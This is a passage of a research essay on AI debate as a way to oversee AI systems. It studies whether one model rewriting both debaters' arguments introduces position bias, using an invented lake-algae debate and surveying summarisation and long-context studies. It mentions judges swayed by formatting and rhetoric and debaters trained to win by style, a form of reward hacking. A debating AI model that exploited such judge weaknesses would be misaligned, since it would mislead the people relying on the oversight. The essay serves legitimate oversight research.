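# Order and position effects when one model rewrites both sides of a debate

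## What the rewriter does and where order enters

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two language models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the debate and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. It rests on the hope that truth is easier to defend than falsehood when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) states this hope in terms of game theory. Both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the debate, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone.

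Experiments partly support this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

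### Why standardise the arguments

One argument may be longer, more technical or more heated than the other, and a judge may respond to these differences instead of the evidence. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of five judge models chose the formatted version between 73 and 97 per cent of the time, against an average of 57 per cent for two human annotators. For human judges, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical manipulation of one side moved verdicts towards it by 8.6 percentage points. The problem gets worse when developers use verdicts to train the debaters, because training then rewards whatever style wins.

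The easiest remedy is to instruct the judge. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells its judge to disregard presentation style, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tells its judge to ignore persuasive language. But the judge still sees the style, so the instruction works only as well as the judge can ignore it. Experimenters can also constrain the debaters. Carro and colleagues capped each turn at 100 words. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked whether people judge better when debaters keep to calm, factual statements, and allowed that the opposite might be true.

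A rewriter is a single language model that receives both arguments and rewrites them to have similar length, tone and vocabulary before the judge reads either. No published debate system appears to do this, so the two-sided rewriter is still only a design.

Researchers have restyled single texts before judging them, with modest results. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting by DeepSeek-V3 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's measured preference for its own answers from 18.7 to 7.2 per cent. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a model judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format, but the judge still badly misgraded 88.9 per cent of them. Style is evidently one of several sources of error, and perhaps a small one in mathematics.

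There is also a case against standardising at all. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that non-experts can gauge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness. A rewriter that evens out these cues may discard information along with bias. Worse, if it keeps more of one side's case than of the other's, it replaces a bias the judge could have noticed with one the judge can't, because the judge never sees the originals.

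### An invented debate and its rewrites

Suppose two models debate whether a new filter caused the fall in algae at Lake Tessel, an imaginary lake. Side A argues that it did:

> The phosphorus filter clearly caused the fall in algae. The town commissioned it in March 2024, and by August the algal count at the outflow had fallen from 60,000 to 22,000 cells per millilitre. Phosphorus is the nutrient that limits algal growth in this basin, and its concentration fell by 45 per cent over the same five months. The fall at Lake Verrin, which is eleven kilometres away and has no filter, was only 10 per cent under the same weather. Temperature very likely had little effect.

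Side B credits a cold summer:

> They want you to thank a machine for the weather! July 2024 was the coldest July in thirty years, and the algae in this lake barely grow below 18 degrees. The water stayed under 18 degrees for all but nine days that summer. In 2011, another cold year, the count dropped to 25,000 with no filter. The filter also stood idle for most of June while the town waited for a spare pump. It may have helped a little, but it did not cause this drop.

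The rewriter receives both texts, A's first, under this prompt:

> Below are two arguments about the same question. Rewrite each in 60 to 90 words of plain, neutral English. Keep every claim, figure and qualification, and add nothing. Remove taunts, boasts and technical words that have a plain equivalent. Rewrite the first argument, then the second.

A plausible output begins with Side A:

> The filter clearly caused the fall in algae. The town started the phosphorus filter in March 2024, and by August the algal count at the outflow had fallen from 60,000 to 22,000 cells per millilitre. Phosphorus is the nutrient that limits algae in this lake, and its level fell by 45 per cent over the same five months. Lake Verrin, eleven kilometres away and without a filter, had a fall of only 10 per cent in the same weather. Temperature probably had little effect.

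It continues with Side B:

> July 2024 was the coldest July in thirty years. The algae in this lake grow little below 18 degrees, and the water stayed under 18 degrees for most of the summer. In 2011, another cold year, the algae count also fell, though there was no filter. The filter lowered phosphorus and may have helped a little, but it was probably not the cause.

Side B lost a good deal in rewriting, though a judge who saw only the two rewrites would have no reason to complain, because both are calm, readable and within the word limit. Side B's rewrite omits the idle pump in June, perhaps its best point against the filter. It changes "all but nine days" to "most of the summer", drops the count of 25,000, and adds "probably" to the flat denial at the end. It also concedes that the filter lowered phosphorus, which only Side A had claimed. Side B's rewrite is 60 words long and Side A's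 is 84.

The rewriter can also treat the sides unequally in a subtler way, by copying the structure of one rewrite in the other. Side A's case states its conclusion, then gives dates and measurements, and ends with a comparison. An argument that builds up to its conclusion, or that relies on attacking the other side's evidence, may be less persuasive in that structure even if the rewriter keeps every sentence.

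### Three kinds of position

In this example, side B came second in both input position and output position. Its original was second in the text the rewriter read, and its rewrite was second in the text the rewriter wrote. Display position, the place in which the judge sees a side, is separate, and the experimenter can set it freely once both rewrites exist.

In the usual format, "rewrite the first, then the second", the model writes the two sides in the same order that it reads them, so swapping the originals changes both input and output position. Separating the two effects requires a prompt that has the model rewrite the second argument before the first.

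Debate experiments already control display position. Carro and colleagues presented the two arguments of each round in both orders, which turned 100 questions into 200 debates. Swapping the order balances any preference the judge has for the first or second text. It cannot restore the mention of the idle pump to Side B's text, because that was lost before the texts were displayed.

### Why the two rewrites have different starting points

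A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes p(next token | all earlier tokens), the probability of every candidate given the text so far, then selects one and appends it. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same next-token probabilities to measure how unlikely an answer is under a given model.

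Write a and b for the two originals, in that order, and rA and rB for their rewrites, and take the instructions as fixed. The probability of the complete output then splits into two steps:

p(rA, rB | a, b) = p(rA | a, b) × p(rB | a, b, rA)

The model samples Side A's rewrite from the first factor, conditioned on the two originals. It samples Side B's from the second, conditioned on the two originals and Side A's finished rewrite. If the prompt puts b first, the roles reverse, and Side A's rewrite comes from p(rA | b, a, rB).

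Suppose the model is impartial between the sides, meaning that its behaviour never depends on which answer a text defends. It can still follow one rule for the first text and a different rule for the second, so it could rewrite the second text worse, or better, every time.

The main difference between the two rewrites is what the model processes between reading a side's argument and rewriting it. It reads b, the opponent's raw argument, before starting rA, and then writes rA, a polished example of what it must produce next, before starting rB. These texts are similar in length, so distance from the source is not the main difference. The example might help by settling the length and level of detail, but it might also invite imitation or let the opponent's claims leak across, as the phosphorus did. The algebra shows that the conditions are unequal, but not whether they harm anyone.

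The asymmetry remains when the model reasons before answering. If it first writes a draft or plan z, the factors become p(z | a, b), p(rA | a, b, z) and p(rB | a, b, z, rA). A plan that lists every claim on both sides could make the final order matter less, but the model also writes the plan one token at a time, so one side's list still comes before the other's.

Order can also matter earlier, in the debate itself. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument from the same round. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), by Carro and colleagues, gave evidence that this format can bias the judge towards the second speaker, so in later work they had both debaters write simultaneously. The result does not carry over directly to rewriting, because a rewriter, unlike a debater, has no motive to exploit the argument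 it sees. Still, rewriting both sides in a single call after a simultaneous debate reintroduces an order.

### Fidelity and the three effects

Fidelity is how far a rewrite keeps the original's claims and adds none of its own. It has two parts:

recall = claims of the original that the rewrite keeps ÷ all claims in the original

precision = claims in the rewrite that the original supports ÷ all claims in the rewrite

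Each opening about Lake Tessel makes seven claims, counting its conclusion. Side A's rewrite keeps all seven. Under a strict rule that a claim must keep its figures and degree of confidence, Side B's rewrite keeps three: the cold July, the growth threshold and the admission that the filter may have helped. Under a looser rule that allows missing figures, it keeps five. Side B's rewrite also makes seven claims, and the original supports all but two of them, the phosphorus concession and the "probably". Side B's recall is 3/7 under the strict rule and 5/7 under the looser one, so an experimenter has to choose the rule before comparing sides.

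A gap like this one has at least three possible causes. The position effect is the change in a side's fidelity caused by its position alone. The side effect is the difference in fidelity between the two sides that remains when their positions are balanced. For instance, a model might handle measurements better than anecdotes, or keep more of the side that matches the answer it would have given. The company effect is the change in a side's rewrite caused by having the opposing text in the same context, whatever the order.

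Some invented recall scores show how the first two combine:

| | Side A placed first | Side B placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of Side A's rewrite | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Recall of Side B's rewrite | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The position effect is 0.10, the amount each side gains by coming first. Averaged over both orders, Side A scores 0.85 and Side B 0.75, so the side effect (the difference between the sides) is also 0.10. These two effects add up to a gap of 0.20 when A comes first and cancel when B does. An experimenter who ran the test only with B first would see equal scores and conclude that the rewriter was fair, so a side-swap test runs the same pair in both orders. If Side A's argument scored 0.92 when the model rewrote it alone, its company effect would be 0.85 − 0.92, or −0.07. Neither order would reveal that loss, because both have the opponent in the context.

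No published experiment appears to have tested for a position effect when one model rewrites both sides of a debate. Zhou and colleagues used the procedure closest in form, to produce pairs of quiz answers that differed in content but not in style. They gave GPT-4.1 a question, a model's natural reply to it, a correct answer and an incorrect one, and asked it in a single prompt to rewrite both answers in the style of the reply. They then measured how surprising each rewritten answer was to a judge model, but no judge chose between them. They acknowledge that they could not check the rewritten answers by hand.

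In the paper's own worked example, the rewriter made the incorrect answer contradict itself. The question is about what makes an action intrinsically permissible, and the natural reply ended "regardless of its consequences". GPT-4.1 added those words to both answers. They fit the correct answer, which says that the action is permissible apart from its effects, but contradict the incorrect one, which says that it is permissible only because of its effects. The shared wording is enough to explain the contradiction, since it came from a reply that agreed with the correct answer. But the prompt template always put the correct answer first, for both reading and writing, so we can't tell from this procedure whether the incorrect answer would have been rewritten better if it had come first.

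## Lead bias and the lost middle, applied to two arguments

The oldest evidence on input position comes from summarisation, where a model also turns one text into another and researchers can check which parts it kept. Much of this evidence concerns news stories, in which journalists usually put the most important facts first, so the first three sentences already make a fairly strong summary, according to *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019).

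Summarisers trained on news learned this shortcut. Kedzie and colleagues found in 2018 that up to 58 per cent of the sentences such systems selected came from the opening of the article. Shuffling the sentences made the systems worse on news, but this could be due to lost position cues or lost coherence. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (2019) separated the two effects and traced the drop mainly to the missing position cues. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, cite a model given only sentence positions that scored 40.08 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, compared with 41.31 for the full model. *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) points out that the shortcut fails on text with a different structure.

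Lead bias is the tendency of a summary to draw too much on the start of its source. We need a standard for "too much" because the start of a news story often deserves the attention. Nakayashiki and Watanabe observed that human readers' highlights on web pages also cluster near the beginning.

In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) generalised lead bias to position bias, meaning overuse of any part of the source relative to human summaries. They divided each article into ten segments of similar length, matched each summary sentence to the article sentence it most resembled, and counted the matches in each segment. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one, which is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much moves and how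 far. If human summaries drew equally on both halves of an article and a model took 70 per cent of its sentences from the first half, a fifth of the model's sentences would have to move by half an article to match.

Chhabra and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-13B, Dolly-v2-7B and two older summarisers on four datasets. The three large language models mostly drew on each part of an article about as much as the human summaries did. The clear exception was XSum, where articles run to as many as 286 sentences and a summary has only one or two. There the models drew heavily on the opening, while the human summaries drew evenly on the whole article. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that the extreme compression may be the cause. If so, a debate rewriter that roughly preserves length should show much less lead bias, since it seldom has to choose what to drop, but a tight word limit would bring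 the bias back.

A model can score well overall and still have strong position bias. Across the models, greater position bias correlated with higher ROUGE-2 scores on XSum (about 0.89) and lower ones on Reddit posts (about −0.89).

### The lost middle

Lead bias concerns what a model selects. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, asked whether a model can use a fact at all when its place changes. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave the model 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were relevant to the question but did not answer it. Liu and colleagues then moved the answering passage from place to place and measured accuracy. With 20 passages, the percentages of correct answers were:

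| Place of the answering passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1 per cent with no passages, slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth passage. Plotted against the answer's position, accuracy forms a U-shaped curve for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3, but LongChat-13B gained little when the answer came at the end.

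The 10-passage version is more relevant here because its inputs averaged 1,476 tokens, close to the roughly 1,600 tokens in two 600-word arguments. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.8 per cent with the answer first, 61.2 with it fifth and 62.4 with it last. At about debate length, then, this model scored much higher with the answer first than in the middle, but only slightly higher with it last.

Current models do far better on this task. Li, Li and colleagues ran a 20-document version on eight models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B, against 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. With 500 questions per language, 2.1 points is about ten questions, which could be little more than noise. Averaged over the eight models, the gap was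 larger in Arabic and Spanish (4.6 points) than in English (3.1). Li and colleagues also describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune to position bias.

Other tests are less encouraging. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), models had to solve a maths problem placed in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of other text. A Qwen model solved 4 per cent of these problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22 per cent and Kimi k2.5 40 per cent. With a second copy of the problem at the end, all nine models scored within four points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end, so the low scores evidently came from the problem's position rather than an inability to solve it. Each condition had only 50 problems.

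The U-shape isn't universal either. In *HELMET* (2024), which used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and on long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the start. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the shape changed with the model, the task and the input length.

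### Faithfulness and the coverage of arguments

Finding one fact is easier than reporting a whole text accurately. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) measured how faithful summaries were to documents at different positions in the input. Their measure is closer to precision than to recall, since a short summary may leave a document out without misreporting it. To avoid counting omissions as errors, they scored each summary sentence against every document and kept the highest score.

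On four of six datasets, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last. Wan and colleagues then reordered the documents for GPT-4o, putting the most important ones at the start, in the middle or at the end:

| Dataset | Average input | Important documents at start | In middle | At end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience | 805 words | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| ArXiv | 5,826 words | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
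| SummHay | 87,913 words | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The MultiXScience inputs are shorter than a pair of 600-word arguments, but GPT-4o still scored more than five points lower on the middle. On the very long SummHay inputs, scores were far higher for the end. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the ArXiv inputs showed no drop in the middle and are seven times as long as those of MultiXScience.

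The scoring can also have a position bias. When Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the faithfulness of summaries, reordering the source documents changed the model's agreement with human annotators by up to 7.8 points. They recommend checking a summary against each document separately.

*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) tests how well summaries cover arguments specifically. Eight open-weight models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, summarised 1,049 Canadian legal cases and the 40 computer-graphics articles of the DRI corpus. GPT-4o split each important argument into small facts, and a judge model marked each fact as present in the summary, missing or wrong. The models omitted facts far more often than they misstated them. In the legal cases, they left out between 28 and 56 per cent of the facts and misstated between 2 and 6 per cent.

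The summaries drew mostly on the start and end of the source, especially for legal cases. In these, coverage also tended to be lower when the important arguments came later on average, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.37 depending on the model and judge. For the scientific articles in DRI, the correlations were weak, mixed in sign and mostly not significant. Elaraby and Litman attribute the difference to the position of the important material, which in the scientific articles happens to fall in the parts the models draw on anyway, but in the legal cases follows no fixed pattern. However, a linear correlation can miss a U-shaped pattern, because the fall in coverage towards the middle and the rise towards the end can cancel out. The negative correlations are therefore better evidence of a bias towards the start than of a lost middle.

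DRI is only partly reassuring for debate. Its articles are dense with claims, like debate arguments, with 74 per cent of their sentences containing part of an argument, compared with 8 per cent in the legal text. But two opposing arguments placed end to end have important claims throughout, including where they meet, and no writing convention puts the best material in the positions the model attends to.

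The type of claim also affects what a summary keeps. In the legal summaries, conclusions survived better than reasons, even after Elaraby and Litman adjusted for length and position. A rewriter with the same tendency could keep each side's claims but drop the reasons for them.

### Why the middle is weak

Language models pass information between tokens through attention. At each layer, a token takes a weighted average over itself and the tokens before it:

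output at token i = Σ wᵢⱼ × vⱼ, for all j ≤ i, where the weights wᵢⱼ sum to 1

Here vⱼ is what token j contributes. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which stops a token from drawing on later ones.

A toy model with four tokens, two layers and equal weights shows how this favours the start. In the second layer, token 4 averages all four representations from the first layer, which are themselves averages. Token 1 contributes to all four of them, but token 4 contributes only to its own. The four tokens' shares in the final result are therefore 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, even before training.

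Real models also have residual connections, which carry a token's own representation past each averaging step. If the toy model gives these half the weight, the shares become 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, which already form a U. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) develops a full theory of this kind, and in its experiment the valley became relatively deeper over the first 100 steps of training. Many models also encode position in a way that weakens attention with distance, which *The Cost of Context* (2026) gives as the main source of the advantage at the end.

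Trained models develop attention sinks, in which the first few tokens of an input absorb surplus attention even when they mean little. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on these sinks. In a rewriter's prompt, the first tokens usually belong to the instructions, so a sink doesn't necessarily help Side A directly.

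In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues moved the same dummy passage through every position in the input and recorded how much attention it received. It received more attention near the start and end than in the middle, and relevance could not explain this U-shaped pattern because the passage never changed.

The causal mask can't be the whole cause, because models without one also favor the start of a text. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues, 2026) studied two embedding models that read a text in both directions and turn it into a single vector for search. The study joined three to six Wikipedia articles and varied their order. The vector represented the first article best and usually represented the articles in second and third place worst. The models' attention was heaviest near the start, but it only partly matched this pattern.

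Training texts are another possible cause. News stories put the main point first, and the examples that teach models to follow instructions commonly put the instruction first. Liu and colleagues compared MPT-30B before and after instruction training. Both versions had a U-shaped curve, but the training reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) instead attributes the lost middle to long-context training that doesn't teach models that any position may matter. The paper reports that training Mistral-7B on questions whose answers lay in short segments of long texts greatly reduced the effect.

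*Lost in the Middle at Birth* calls the weak middle structurally inevitable, but its theory describes models at the start of training. The small gaps that Li and colleagues found suggest that training can offset most of this weakness, at least for looking up facts.

### What a U-shape predicts for two arguments

If Side A's 600 words come before Side B's 600, the middle half of the input runs from word 301 to word 900 and contains the second half of Side A's argument and the first half of Side B's. Under a U-shaped position effect, Side A should lose more of its later claims and Side B more of its earlier ones. Side B's opening claim, often its most important, falls in the weak middle of the input, while Side A's is at the very start, the strongest position.

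Some invented recall scores show how this differs from pure lead bias and pure recency (a steady advantage for later text), assuming that each half of an argument contains the same number of claims:

| Pattern | A, first half | A, second half | B, first half | B, second half | Side A overall | Side B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shape | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lead bias | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
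| Recency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.925 |

Lead bias gives Side A an advantage of 0.10, and recency gives Side B the same advantage. The symmetrical U gives neither side an advantage in overall recall, but it can still be unfair. If the Lake Tessel arguments ran to 600 words each, with their points in the same order, Side A would be more likely to lose its comparison with Lake Verrin, and Side B its record cold July. If the sides were swapped, Side B would keep the cold July and be more likely to lose the idle pump. An experimenter who computed one recall score per side would see no position effect in either order, so each half of an argument needs its own score.

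Real curves are rarely symmetrical. A model with a curve like GPT-3.5-Turbo's, which starts high and ends much lower, would favour Side A overall, mainly by preserving its opening.

The context also grows as the model writes. Suppose each rewrite, like each original, is 600 words long. When the model begins Side A's rewrite, the context holds 1,200 words, and Side A's original is the first half. When it begins Side B's, the context holds 1,800 words. Side B's original is now the middle third, and Side A's finished rewrite is in the favoured place at the end. If the U-shape applies to this growing context, all of Side B's argument is at a disadvantage. Pure recency would then favour neither side, because each original ends 600 words before its own rewrite begins. Lead bias favours Side A whether position is measured in the initial input or in the growing context.

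The nearest experiment used videos. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, gave models two or four videos in one prompt, asked for a separate summary of each, and rotated the order. Input and output position therefore changed together, as they do in the usual rewriting format. Coverage is the share of a human-written reference that a summary preserves, and for two videos their measure of bias is:

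(coverage of second video − coverage of first) ÷ (coverage of second video + coverage of first)

On short household videos, GPT-5.4 scored −15 per cent, which favours the first video, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +18 per cent, which favours the second. Coverage of 0.575 for the first video and 0.425 for the second would give a score of −15 per cent. On news videos, both models were within 0.3 per cent of zero. Each setting used only 27 groups of videos, so the individual figures are uncertain, but they don't support a single rule about which position is better. Where GPT-5.4 covered the second video less well, its summaries were often more generic and left out concrete actions. Side B's rewrite in the Lake Tessel example lost detail in a similar way.

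The size of the effect in a debate is uncertain. Most of the measurements come from much longer inputs: the legal cases average about 4,400 words, the DRI articles 6,500, and some of the retrieval tests run to 128,000 tokens. Near debate length, the clearest effects come from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old models. Rewriting may also be less vulnerable than question answering, since the model can work through its source sentence by sentence. But a rewrite has to preserve every claim, figure and qualification, so a two-point gap in finding a single answer does not rule out a larger gap in rewriting.

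## One overview of opposing news articles, in all six orders

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used American news articles that took opposite sides on abortion, unlike most of the texts in the other experiments. Many of the articles were close to debate length.

Ma collected 120 articles of 300 to 1,600 words from six US outlets and labelled each by hand as pro (supporting abortion rights), con (opposing them) or neutral. Ma sorted them into 40 triplets, each with one article of each stance from the same length band, such as 500 to 600 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each triplet in all six orders and wrote an overview of 150 to 220 words for each order, producing 240 overviews. The prompt always asked for a neutral text that "fairly represents all sides".

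Each article therefore came first for two overviews, second for two and third for two. Its wording never changed, as in a side-swap test, so a consistent difference in how closely the overviews resembled it must come from the order.

### Three measures of resemblance

Ma compared every overview with each of its three source articles, using three automatic measures.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the rewriter had kept Side B's point about the idle pump in the Lake Tessel example as "For most of June the filter was idle", the longest sequence shared with Side B's original sentence would be "for most of June the", five of the rewritten sentence's eight words. "Filter" and "idle" would not count because they come earlier in the original, even though the rewrite keeps the fact.

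BERTScore tolerates paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use a language model to turn each token into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Applied to an overview and a source, the measure has two parts:

BERTScore recall = average, over the source's tokens, of each token's best match in the overview

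BERTScore precision = average, over the overview's tokens, of each token's best match in the source

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two older measures based on word overlap score "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars" is. BERTScore is designed to avoid this error. Its recall and precision differ from those that make up fidelity because they count similar tokens, not claims.

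*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to checking claims. It uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The method scores pairs of sentences from the source and the summary, then combines the scores. On the paper's benchmark, it separated consistent from inconsistent summaries with 74.4 per cent balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

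### A first-place advantage on one measure

On BERTScore, overviews resembled an article more when the model had read it first. The differences between places were:

| Stance of article | First minus second | First minus third | Second minus third | Eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 0.038 | 0.028 | −0.010 | 0.072 |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.071 |
| Con | 0.024 | 0.021 | −0.003 | 0.038 |

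Eta squared, the share of variation in scores that position accounts for, was about 7 per cent for pro and neutral articles and 4 per cent for con articles. First place had a statistically significant advantage over both second and third place for all three stances, but second and third never differed significantly. This looks more like lead bias than a U-shape, which would have put third place clearly above second.

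Neither ROUGE-L nor SummaC differed significantly by position after Ma corrected for running nine tests. ROUGE-L came close for pro articles, with a corrected p-value of 0.055, and its average scores were also higher for the first article. SummaC showed almost no effect except for con articles, where the corrected p-value was 0.177.

Ma used a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the variation between positions with the variation within them. It appears to treat all 240 overviews as independent, even though there are only 40 pro articles, each scored six times. If so, with three positions and 240 scores, eta squared should equal 2F ÷ (2F + 237), where F is the test statistic. The reported F of 9.25 for pro articles gives 0.072, which matches the reported eta squared.

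Counting repeated measurements as independent may well make the evidence here look weaker than it is, although it usually does the opposite. Every article appears equally often in every position, so differences between articles cancel out of the comparison, but this analysis still treats them as noise. The test would overstate the evidence only if the position effect varied more from article to article than the articles' average scores do. That seems unlikely for articles of such different lengths, though comparing each article with itself across positions would have settled the question.

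### What a gap of 0.02 to 0.04 can mean

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because BERTScore has two scales. Raw scores fall in a narrow range near the top, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b), where b is the average score of random pairs of sentences

PyPI's page for *BERTScore*, the standard software package, gives an example in which rescaling turns a raw score of 0.959 into 0.759, which implies a b of about 0.83. With that b, a raw gap of 0.03 would become 0.18 after rescaling, and a rescaled gap of 0.03 would correspond to a raw gap of only 0.005. Ma doesn't say which scale the study used but describes the scores as low. That fits the rescaled version, since even unrelated sentences score about 0.83 on the raw scale.

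Measuring the first-place advantage against the spread of scores avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on which scale Ma used. Ma's test statistics imply an advantage of between 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations, so order has a moderate effect relative to the other differences between overviews and articles.

But a moderate change in BERTScore could reflect different kinds of changes in the text. If the raw precision of a 200-token overview rises by 0.03, its tokens gain 6 in total. That gain could come from one new 20-token sentence whose tokens each match the source better by 0.3, or from a slight shift in vocabulary that raises all 200 tokens by 0.03. The new sentence might add a claim from the first article, while the shift in vocabulary might add none.

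Ma favours the explanation that the model adopts the vocabulary and argumentative structure of the article it reads first. This would explain a clear effect on BERTScore and little effect on the other measures, but Ma did not examine wording or structure directly. Adopting the first article's language and structure would be a serious fault in a debate rewriter even if every claim survived, because the common form could be the first side's language with the insults removed.

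BERTScore is also poor at telling whether two sentences make the same claim. "The filter caused the fall in algae" and "the filter did not cause the fall in algae" share nearly all their words and would probably score as very similar. *Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) notes that BERTScore often matches sentences that share a topic but state different facts. The paper compares several methods with the judgements of professional annotators, who had marked which source sentences contributed to each summary. On XSum, 69 per cent of the sentences BERTScore picked were correct. A cross-encoder, a model that reads two sentences together and scores how closely their meanings match, reached 78 per cent.

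The BERTScore results may also leave out the later parts of the longer articles. According to the PyPI page, RoBERTa, the model behind Ma's scores, cuts off any text after 510 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Ma split articles into chunks to fit this limit for SummaC but describes no such step for BERTScore. If the software cut the longer articles, their scores measure only how closely the overview resembles their openings. An overview that drew more on the first few paragraphs of the whole input would then be enough to produce the first-place advantage.

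Fidelity may also have been unequal even though SummaC showed no effect. Ma averaged the score over all the chunks of an article, so a claim fully supported by one of three chunks and not mentioned in the other two would get about a third of the credit. Much of a balanced overview also comes from the other two articles, and the article it is being compared with may not support that content. Most importantly, SummaC is closer to a measure of precision than of recall, so an overview that dropped most of the con article's claims but misstated none of them would not lose points for the omission. Ma acknowledges that SummaC is insensitive to subtle biases in content.

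### From one overview to two rewrites

Even with a perfect measure, this experiment would still differ somewhat from debate rewriting. Xu and colleagues asked for a separate summary of each video, but Ma asked for one joint text, so three articles of 550 words each had to share 220 words, or 13 per cent of their combined length. A rewriter that gives each side its own word limit removes this competition for space, and perhaps most of the effect with it.

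Ma did not record the order in which the overview presented the sides. If the model tended to open with the article it had read first, input position and output position changed together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The prompt listed the stances as "pro, neutral, and con" for every article order. This constant wording can't explain the first-place advantage, but it may have led the model to present the sides in that order.

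The articles also differ from debate speeches. Ma matched them for length but describes no matching by event, so a triplet could contain three separate stories about abortion. A model combining unrelated stories might build its overview around the first. Two debaters answer the same question, so a model rewriting their speeches doesn't have to choose a main story. The closest comparison to a debate would use only the two orders that put the neutral article last (pro-con-neutral and con-pro-neutral), but Ma's tests pool these with the other four.

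Because the study used one model and one topic, it is also unclear how far the direction of the effect generalises. In a simpler experiment, Rahimi and colleagues joined two documents in both orders, using 500 examples from each of three datasets of news and dialogue. They used the cross-encoder to count how many sentences of each document the summary drew on. Of 15 comparisons, 11 significantly favoured the document in second place and two, both from Llama-3.2-1B, favoured the first. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for instance, drew on an average of 4.03 sentences of a CNN/Daily Mail article when it came first and 4.77 when it came second.

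These results are evidence against assuming that the first text always gains. They don't refute Ma, because the five models were small or old and the documents weren't chosen to oppose each other. The effects were also modest, at most 0.84 of a sentence.

Rahimi and colleagues also checked which parts of each document the models used. In 27 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the documents made no significant difference to which parts were used. If the same held for debates, position would affect how much of each side survived but, contrary to what a U-shape predicts, would have little effect on which parts of that side were kept.

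### Grouped and shuffled texts

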